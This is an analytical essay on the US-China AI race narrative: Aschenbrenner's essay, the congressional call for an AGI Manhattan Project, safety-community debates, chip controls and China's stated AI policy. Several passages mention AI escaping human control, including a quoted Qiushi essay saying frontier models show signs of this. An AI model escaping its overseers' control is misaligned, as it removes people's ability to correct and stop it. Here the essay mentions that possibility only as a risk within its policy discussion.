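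The argument soon spread. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about protecting America's lead, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would help China. OpenAI's March 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times and cited competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright limits on training data. That spring, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters said America would lose to China without the ban. It did not become law. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal could get it done.

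In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He points out that it requires three assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes a country safer than the rules would. He disputes all three, noting against the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. That is a strong objection if the two countries are competing over ordinary products, but someone who believes in a fast takeoff could answer that a lead of a few weeks at the right moment would be enough. The AI risk community's ideas can therefore make the case for deregulation harder to refute.

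But the companies didn't depend on those ideas. Zuckerberg's argument in his 2018 testimony assumed only that Chinese companies were good competitors, and he was still using much the same argument in August 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". It also quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

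### Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the clearest case of someone from the AI risk community promoting the race. He came out of effective altruism and had worked for the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was studying how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, after he raised concerns about its security, according to Aalborg University. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. It predicted that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and that superintelligence would follow soon after.

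His chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, relies on how fast he expects technology to advance after that. He thinks superintelligence could squeeze a century of military progress into less than ten years, a speedup of at least ten times. A two-year lead would then equal twenty years or more of ordinary progress. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks such a lead would even let a country find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons. But if progress were only three times as fast as usual, a two-year lead would equal six years, which wouldn't obviously decide a war between nuclear powers.

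Aschenbrenner did not say that China was already racing to AGI. He thought its models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. It could then catch up in two ways:

- **Building more:** China could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's A100, though at two or three times the cost for the same performance. It had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total, and he expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would.
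- **Stealing the methods:** American labs' better algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But their security was so poor that he expected China to take the key ideas within one or two years.

He concluded that the United States should assume China would make an all-out effort. He also expected China to take notice as American companies built the trillion-dollar clusters he was urging them to build, so his advice could help cause the race he predicted. He would answer that China will wake up anyway as AI becomes obviously powerful, and that a country that waits for proof will have wasted its lead.

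Aschenbrenner also argues in the chapter that a lead would leave time for safety. Dario Amodei published much the same argument nineteen months later. Aschenbrenner thought labs might need to pause in the middle of the takeoff or devote much of their compute to alignment.

He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, he argued, because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by cheating. If both had agreed to have none, a secret programme to build a few could have been decisive. He thought an AI treaty would be more like an agreement to have none, because a country that gained a few months by cheating might win everything. He therefore wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly going to win before offering China a deal, in which it would promise not to interfere in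 China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI. This plan is close to the entente strategy Amodei described in October.

Aschenbrenner had money at stake too. Lawfare noted at the time that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. By 2026 the fund reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It would profit from the huge build-out he recommended even if China never joined the race. He may well have believed what he wrote, and investing according to one's beliefs isn't dishonest.

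The essay spread quickly. Within three weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed ten takeaways and cautioned that Aschenbrenner was an investor and that most people in the industry didn't share his view of AGI. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay online. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of Situational Awareness* restated Aschenbrenner's claim about military dominance using the community's own term, "decisive strategic advantage".

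### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its top recommendation. In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

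The recommendation defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then sets a different threshold by adding that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The full report is nearly 800 pages long but mentions AGI only a handful of times, in connection with the proposal to race for it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was then an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, so the defence industry was much more directly connected to the commission than Aschenbrenner was.

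Many people assumed that *Situational Awareness* had inspired the proposal. The essay had appeared five months earlier, it called for a national effort to reach superintelligence first, and people in Washington had read it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than a hundred specialists, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. This is reasonable evidence that he made the proposal easier to take seriously, but it doesn't show that the commissioners got it from him.

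There is better evidence about who proposed it. In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide, said he had "put this idea on the table". He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He wanted America to be the first mover because he preferred that a democracy have the technology. He didn't mention Aschenbrenner in the interview. He may still have read the essay or talked to people who had, but that is only a guess.

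The comparison with the atomic bomb also predated the essay. Altman had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015 and warned officials about a Chinese one in 2017. In March 2024, three months before the essay, Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen was comparing AGI to the bomb and worrying that American labs were easy to spy on. Andreessen was one of the AI risk community's fiercest opponents, so he was very unlikely to be passing on its message.

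If Kuiken did borrow from Aschenbrenner, he left out most of the safety argument. When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he said there were definitely risks along the way and that "we're gonna have to confront those issues". He didn't suggest using any of America's lead to slow down. Arguing for a lead on safety grounds carries this risk, because a listener can accept the goal of a lead and forget the safety reasons for it.

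Some people who disliked the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon adopted the aim of American leadership in AGI. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) thought that the Apollo programme was a better model because it involved much more of society. But they agreed that American leadership was vital to the country's economy and security.

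### "We contributed to this"

The news upset many readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. In a thread called *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one participant, who had spent the day crying about it, wrote, "we contributed to this". The participant said that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, but that the groundwork was laid before he got involved, and that the community had been careless and self-aggrandising.

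Michael Dickens, another participant, also felt sad but did not feel guilty. He wrote that he might have been able to do more to prevent it, but it wasn't obvious what. A user called akash thought the essay had probably influenced the commission, but asked whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write the China chapter the way he did. As far as akash knew, most effective altruists opposed anything that might start a war between great powers.

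Someone answered that Aschenbrenner owed a good part of his influence and intellectual growth to the community, and doubted that he would have written the essay without it or mentors such as Holden Karnofsky. Akash accepted this but denied that it made everyone responsible. Nuclear weapons also depended on the physicists of the 1930s, Akash argued, and Aschenbrenner's mentors surely hadn't hoped he would make an arms race more likely.

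The two were answering different questions. Aschenbrenner's career is good evidence that the community helped produce the essay, but the people who taught him about superintelligence are not to blame for a conclusion many of them rejected. The case for blame is strongest against those who had themselves argued that democracies must reach superintelligence first. They couldn't easily disown that argument when a government commission repeated it.

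A harsher critic in the thread thought the whole movement should have foreseen that its warnings would encourage people to build superintelligence. Someone replied that it seemed true that AI would be immensely powerful, and asked whether people should have lied about it.

The thread then turned to chip controls, which the community had supported more deliberately. One participant noted that the controls were popular among people working on AI policy and asked whether supporting them was really so different from supporting an arms race. Another called them a declaration of hostility and argued that forcing the two economies apart would leave each country with less to lose from a race. Anyone who wanted to prevent one, this participant wrote, "couldn't pick a worse policy". A third didn't go that far but had thought at the time that the work on chip controls was a mistake. After seeing effective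 altruists celebrate it as a great success, this person expected that the movement's future work on AI policy would probably do more harm than good.

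## Critics within AI safety who call the turn against China a mistake

Some of the sharpest criticism of the entente strategy has come from people who fear AI at least as much as Dario Amodei does. Most of them think a race would make a catastrophe more likely, whoever won. They agree much less about chip controls. A few reject them outright, while others object only to the talk of dominance.

### A race with no winner

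In October 2024, the month Amodei proposed the entente, Max Tegmark, whose group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, answered him in *The Hopium Wars*. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

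He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. If a company claimed to be hiding its plan from competitors, he would call that a lie, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's AGI is under control. But a company might still hide a plan because it expects to win, or because it fears that its methods would improve its rivals' products. Even so, his challenge still held up almost two years later, when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

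Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards. AGI, like an unapproved drug, would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers already do. Tegmark expects countries to adopt such standards out of self-interest. The United States and China could then align their rules and press other countries to follow. If this delayed AGI by a couple of decades, he thinks the delay would be worthwhile.

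One reader objected to Tegmark's slogan that the only winning move is not to play. The reader wrote that the winning move is an agreement, and that countries have been bad at reaching agreements on nuclear weapons and the climate. Another asked what would change Tegmark's mind. This reader argued that if there were compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible and planned to take less care than the Americans, the United States would have to either try to get there first, which is basically the entente, or hold back and hope. The reader didn't think the evidence showed this, but warned that many people would have reasons to pretend it did.

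Tegmark rejected the choice. He said neither government needs an agreement to hold back, because neither the Communist Party nor Washington wants to let a company build something that would overthrow it. He thought leaders hadn't acted on this because a disinformation campaign like the tobacco industry's had kept them from understanding the danger. He didn't name any circumstances in which he would support the entente.

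Tegmark's position is consistent if loss of control is nearly certain, because there is then nothing to gain by being first. It is weaker at lower odds, since a government that puts the risk at 10% and is sure its rival will go ahead might reasonably prefer to compete. The reader had asked what to do if Chinese leaders didn't stop, but Tegmark only explained why well-informed leaders would.

### What the winner does next

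Gwern Branwen's objection applies even if nobody loses control of AI. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he accepts that the United States could well reach AGI a year or two before China, since only the United States is racing. But doing so would show everyone else that AGI was possible and give them clues about how to build it. He imagines Xi Jinping realising his mistake, declaring a national emergency and starting a crash programme. Gwern asks supporters of a race what they would do in the year before that programme succeeded.

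Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same thing once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb projects. The American bomb made other countries want one, especially the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up. That might in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen. Gwern also rules out asking the AGIs for a way out, because the only options left to them might be ones their owners had already refused.

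Leopold Aschenbrenner and Amodei's answer is to offer China a deal once it is clearly losing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* contrasts such plans with the use or threat of force to stop rival AI programmes. It notes that the plans' supporters don't confidently predict success and tend to present their approach as the best available chance. China might also fail to catch up if self-improving AI turns a short lead into a lasting one.

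That would give the winner more time, but it wouldn't settle who decides how to use that time. Gwern asks supporters of a race who "you" is in their plans. Someone who recommended racing in 2024 had no say over which president would hold the lead, or what that president would want. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of the lead on safety. The plan needs an American government that cares about alignment, and they think the Trump administration has shown little sign of that. It also needs China to accept American terms without attacking first. They add that even if everything went well abroad, a monopoly on superintelligence could help someone become a dictator at home.

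### Does racing serve a country's own interest?

Tegmark's argument needs a high chance of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, try to reach a similar conclusion while granting, at first, four things that supporters of a race believe:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI, while competitors don't, gains a decisive strategic advantage.
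3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing to AGI or is likely to.

They argue that even on these terms, alignment would remove only one of five dangers. AI that obeyed its owners could still help a malicious group seize power, give a frightened rival a reason to start a war, or disrupt society until its institutions collapsed. People might also gradually hand over control because machines did each job more cheaply. Countries would need laws and agreements to deal with most of these dangers, and a race leaves less time to put those in place.

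Racing also makes technical safety research less useful. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour achieves little if its developer can't stop after a failed test without falling behind rivals. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the winner would dominate anyone. A country might need to be far ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. The authors summarise their argument with invented payoffs for one of two countries, changing one number at each step:

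| | Both hold back | Race alone | Left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of a race see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows describe a prisoner's dilemma. In the last row, a country should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

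The third row supports restraint less than the authors suggest. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy there, but a country still never does worse by racing, and does better if its rival races too. Only the last row gives a country a positive reason to hold back. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much the two countries could gain by cooperating, which is harder to establish than the dangers of a race.

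It also depends on trust. If the rival will hold back with probability p, then by the numbers in the last row, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). A country should therefore hold back if p is above one third. If cooperation raised the first payoff to 4 instead of 5, p would have to be above one half. (The authors use the numbers mainly to rank the outcomes, so these thresholds are only illustrations.)

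The table leaves out a point that supports the authors' argument. It sets the payoff for being left behind at 0 throughout, but that payoff should be higher if AGI may not let the winner dominate. If it were above 1, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and think that a country's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. But many supporters of the entente have that situation in mind, and whether a country should race in it depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −10, and that the rival racing alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country with an even chance of winning should join only if that raises the risk by less than eight percentage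 points. If a catastrophe is worth −100, the limit is less than one point. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing if they differ on how bad extinction would be.

In October 2026 the two philosophers and Matthew Rendall applied the argument to international relations. They warn that the United States could lose a race it had provoked, that the race could cause a war, and that AI could escape everyone's control. They are cautious about predicting war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. But the same complacency would make leaders more likely to lose control of AI.

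They also propose that a country share what it learns about alignment with its rivals, which it can do without a treaty. Each government has a reason to do this because none wants a rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States likewise told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that a method that makes AI do what its owner wants can also make it a better product or weapon.

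### Talking a race into existence

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, but he disputes that China is already racing for that advantage.

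He worries that the story could come true by provoking China to race. It could also weaken the people in China who argue for caution. Transformer gives an example from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, which Samm Sacks of New America attended. The Trump administration had just published its AI Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said its opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but supporters of a future treaty might come from meetings like this one.

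In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer, conservatives accused him of schmoozing with Chinese officials, and the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns against superintelligence, believes the prophecy of an AI race has already come true. Replying to a 2025 LessWrong post called *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, he said that two years earlier only American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had been stoking a race to AGI, but that others had since joined in. He said he had been trying to stop people from "hyperstitioning" the race into existence, which means making it real by getting people to believe in it.

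Advocates of racing usually answer that China would race whatever Americans said or did. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025) says they make this argument more often than they defend an American effort while admitting it might trigger a Chinese one. The essay criticizes people for usually debating whether there is a race and leaving the other assumptions unexamined, such as whether the winner would gain world domination or merely another technological lead.

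Neither side can show what Beijing would have done if Americans had talked differently, because Beijing was also reacting to ChatGPT and the chip controls. The journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of the race story, thinks DeepSeek's success made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. If he is right, a Chinese company caused part of what critics blame on American rhetoric. The Shanghai remark is still evidence that the rhetoric does some damage.

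### Who is "China"?

In August 2023 the newsletter of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety reported that the United States and China had been competing for AI chips for years. It said China's efforts to preserve its access included smuggling, buying chips just below the legal limit and investing in its own chip industry. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who generally admired the newsletter, wrote to complain.

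Sourbut questioned who "China" referred to. It seemed to him that various people and organisations had taken the actions attributed to China, with no single plan behind them. Nvidia, an American company, had helped by designing chips to fit under the American limit. He thought much of the competition for chips was between companies in the same country. Google and Microsoft, for instance, care more about each other's supply than about Alibaba's because they compete for the same customers. He proposed writing "people and organisations in China" unless the government itself had acted.

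One reader agreed that people in the West overlook how much disagreement lies behind a Chinese decision, but thought Sourbut underrated governments' influence. Taiwan's government, for example, had put up half the money to start TSMC. Sourbut replied that he had meant only that governments hadn't directed AI development the way they directed the space race, not that they had no influence.

Another reader defended the usual wording, saying that people who call Google American mean that it pays taxes and hires staff in the United States, follows American rules, and would be an asset to the country in a conflict. A third reader expected governments to take over their AI companies eventually, and thought that language denying a real race would mislead people. Sourbut answered that nobody could be so sure of the future, that precise wording takes little effort, and that wrongly assuming a conflict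 could help to start one.

His complaint is modest, but the wording can affect what people want done. If "China" smuggles chips, the obvious response is to punish a hostile government, whereas if traders do it, customs inspections may be enough. But careless phrasing doesn't prove that the writer is a hawk, and Hendrycks later co-wrote a strategy that rejects a race to monopolise superintelligence.

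### Chip controls and the language of winning

Oliver Habryka wrote in the forum thread about the Manhattan Project proposal that the community's work on chip controls had been a mistake. He thought it was likely to make the race worse. That work also lowered his opinion of the community's AI policy efforts, though the FTX scandal lowered it more.

The participant who called the controls a declaration of hostility also argued that they are hard to justify unless an arms race is coming sooner or later, so anyone who backs them must find an arms race acceptable. That doesn't follow, because someone may back them to keep dangerous AI in fewer countries or to have something to trade in negotiations. But such motives, even if good, don't answer Habryka's objection, which is about effects.

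A better reply is that rivals don't need much trust to make an agreement if they can check on each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War, and they put more weight on verification and penalties than on goodwill. Controls might even give Beijing a reason to negotiate. Still, the two governments would have to agree to talk before inspections could begin, and hostility can prevent them from agreeing.

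Other critics of the race don't share Habryka's view of the controls, or don't address them. Tegmark focuses on the entente's call for "scaling quickly" and makes no separate case against restricting chips. Sourbut's complaint was about wording. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors as one of a racing country's two priorities, so they would object to controls meant to win a race, but they leave open whether some forms of deterrence are worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues take the American decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing, while supporters of the controls thought it threw away a lead.

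The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence soon, but he supports export controls. In a 2025 post about the chip diffusion rules, he mocked the government as determined to lose the AI race while claiming to want to win it, and wrote that it should at least try if winning was the priority.

A commenter found it bizarre that Mowshowitz would complain about the other side running the race badly if he thought a race would be a disaster. The commenter called this mistake "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people who think abstractly see where a bad line of reasoning leads and become almost offended when others don't follow it to the end. The commenter admitted to sometimes feeling the same irritation at shopkeepers who charge less than the market price out of kindness, and also compared the mistake to the old joke in which a guillotine jams for two prisoners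 and the third, an engineer, tells the executioners that he can see what the problem is.

Someone replied that Mowshowitz was making a conditional argument. He was writing for people who wanted America to build superintelligence first, and showing that even they should want chip controls. He could argue this without sharing their goal, and he had his own reasons for supporting the controls.

The defence is logically sound, but it has a practical weakness. An advocate who accepts the goal of winning in order to be heard sets aside the main question, which is whether anyone should be trying to win. If officials later decide that winning requires fewer safety rules, he has to dispute that judgment or make an argument against the goal that they have never heard from him. People can keep the goal without the safety reasons, as with Michael Kuiken's Manhattan Project. Conditional arguments are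 safer when the person making them also says he disagrees with the goal, as Mowshowitz often does.

### Were the critics wrong about China?

*Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* accuses the AI risk community of making confident mistakes, all in the same direction, and then failing to admit them. The post quotes Leahy saying in a podcast that there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries, and another writer claiming that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building AGI. It also lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, in one reader's paraphrase, had suggested that the Communist Party would prefer narrow AI it could control. The post asks how many people had supported a pause because they believed only Western labs mattered.

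Leahy answered that his statement had been accurate two years earlier, that he often changed his mind, and that his more recent interviews reflected this. He compared himself to someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession and then faced criticism in 2008. The comparison is imperfect, because a statement about risk is partly about the future. He would have a better defence if he had said only that China wasn't racing in 2023.

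Lovely had a stronger reply. The post included him because he had written that the congressional commission's report gave no evidence for Jacob Helberg's claim about a Chinese race to AGI, but he had never said that China definitely wasn't racing. He conceded that part of a comment by Gwern he had shared no longer held up so well. But he noted that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models hadn't advanced the absolute frontier, and he still didn't think they showed a Chinese race to AGI.

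The author then asked Lovely what evidence would change his mind. Lovely suggested something dramatic, such as the Chinese government putting large amounts of compute into projects it owned or had under contract. By that standard, he said, the American government wasn't racing either, although some American companies were. The author thought this was quibbling over definitions, because Chinese labs had obviously caught up, with or without a central plan, and were giving their models away.

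They were partly arguing about different predictions. The post makes a good case that people underestimated how capable Chinese AI would become, but a much weaker one that they misjudged whether China's government was trying to reach AGI first. One sympathetic reader accepted that Chinese AI had turned out to matter and that its openness had been a surprise. But the reader said the author's further claim, that a Western slowdown is useless because China won't follow, was a theory rather than an observation.

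Another reader drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. If Chinese labs learn from American models and soon match them, then slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down while Chinese labs still depend on American ones, but it gets weaker as they become able to advance on their own, since a pause would then let them take the lead. So the critics' mistake about Chinese capabilities counts against a long pause by America alone, even if they were right about Beijing's intentions.

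One participant suspected that opponents of a race had been slow to point out Chinese progress because doing so might speed the race up. If that guess is right, their silence probably didn't slow anyone down, and it made their other claims about China easier to dismiss once DeepSeek became famous.

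## What China was doing, and what chip controls changed

China's government publishes its aims for AI at length, so documents can settle some of the dispute about its intentions. The 2017 plan that alarmed American defence circles called for China to keep pace with the world's best AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Americans who saw this as a bid for leadership were right, but the plan gave no date for building AGI.

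In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot. The same statement called for guarding against risks. It came five months after ChatGPT's release and six months after the American chip rules, so either could have prompted it.

The AI+ initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, mainly aims to spread the use of AI. Its targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices are more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. That October, the Party's proposals for the five-year plan beginning in 2026 called for carrying out AI+ in full. The proposals used their most urgent phrase, "extraordinary measures", only for technologies in which China depends on other countries,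 including chips and machine tools. The effort to make chips is therefore the closest thing to a crash programme in these documents.

Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China could have a secret superintelligence project that its public plans don't mention, but anyone who claims it does needs other evidence.

### Spending and computing power

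Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China's capital spending on AI would reach $84–98 billion that year, with the government supplying more than half. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend over $300 billion in the same year, mostly on data centres. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Private investment figures understate China's spending on AI because much of it comes through state funds.

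The state funds also suggest that the government cares most about chips. A national chip fund set up in 2024 has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times the 60 billion yuan in a national AI fund announced in January 2025.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. China's published budgets show the government paying for chip factories, data centres and many ordinary uses of AI. They don't show large amounts of government compute going to AGI projects, which is Garrison Lovely's test for a state race.

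### Chinese companies that want AGI

Some Chinese companies have much more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in interviews that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI its primary objective in February 2025, when the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on computing over three years. By September he was describing superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

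According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". That would be a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called this "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an obvious exception.

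By the ordinary meaning of race dynamics, some Chinese companies are in the race, even though they have commercial reasons to talk this way. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing, and its investors want to hear about growth. American labs have commercial reasons too, and people still consider Google to be racing.

Chinese companies' goals don't show what the government has decided. A company can pursue AGI with its own money while officials care mainly about factories and exports. The distinction may not last, since the Party could direct or take over a successful project whenever it chose. For now, there is good evidence that Chinese companies are racing to AGI, but little that the state is.

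### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI, under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan wanted AI to remain under human control at all times.

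jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who had analysed the 2022 chip rules, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers thought it might be only the journal's view, and some took the Chinese term for "explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Eleven days later, the journal's website published *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract that repeated the passage word for word, which suggests the editors stood by it.

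The essay fits what Chinese leaders had been saying for months. In July, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. He compared it to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. The state news agency Xinhua added in a commentary, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), that without reins the horse might turn wild. In September, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

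None of this commits China to slowing down. Xi wants AI to advance quickly, and the essay asks for industry to have room to experiment. Chinese officials could believe that AI might be catastrophic and still decide to build it, as OpenAI's founders did, particularly if they thought the Americans were careless. But the warning weakens one argument for racing, that Beijing could never be interested in a safety agreement because it doesn't see the danger.

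### What the controls cost Chinese labs

In July 2024 Liang told 36Kr that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, and DeepSeek's later troubles support his claim. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

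More recent evidence concerns the computing power that Chinese companies rent overseas, which the American rule of November 2026 restricts. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, normally leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. This is a worst-case forecast from people who may want to discourage the rule or explain a delay in advance. Still, it suggests that Moonshot had come to depend heavily on chips outside China.

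Zhipu has fallen behind on GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source told The Business Times that the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027, but that the delay so far was partly due to American labs' safeguards against distillation. Distillation means training a model on answers from a more capable one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at preventing it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the chip controls and these safeguards, so a slowdown in 2027 would not by itself show that the controls had worked.

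### How Chinese labs kept up

The first chip controls left a gap that DeepSeek exploited. To make the H800 for China, Nvidia roughly halved the speed at which its chips exchange data but kept most of their computing power. A large model runs across many chips, so slow data exchange can leave them idle much of the time. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication and scheduled the work so that data moved while the other units calculated.

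DeepSeek's V3 model used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. The company estimated that the final training run, on 2,048 chips, cost $5.6 million, excluding salaries, research and failed experiments.

The controls clearly influenced where DeepSeek looked for efficiency gains, but that doesn't mean they backfired. Every lab wants cheaper training, and a company with ten times as many chips can also use the methods DeepSeek published. The controls would have backfired on capability only if the efficiency gains they prompted were worth more than the chips they withheld. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, knew the value of both and still wanted the chips.

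Distillation also helped Chinese labs by letting them benefit from an American company's computing power without owning it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that its growing use could undercut the chip restrictions. Distillation can help a lab stay close to the model it copies, but a lab that relies on it has trouble overtaking that model.

Smuggling also offset some of the shortage. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, it is hard to tell whether smuggling was a minor source of China's AI chips or a main one.

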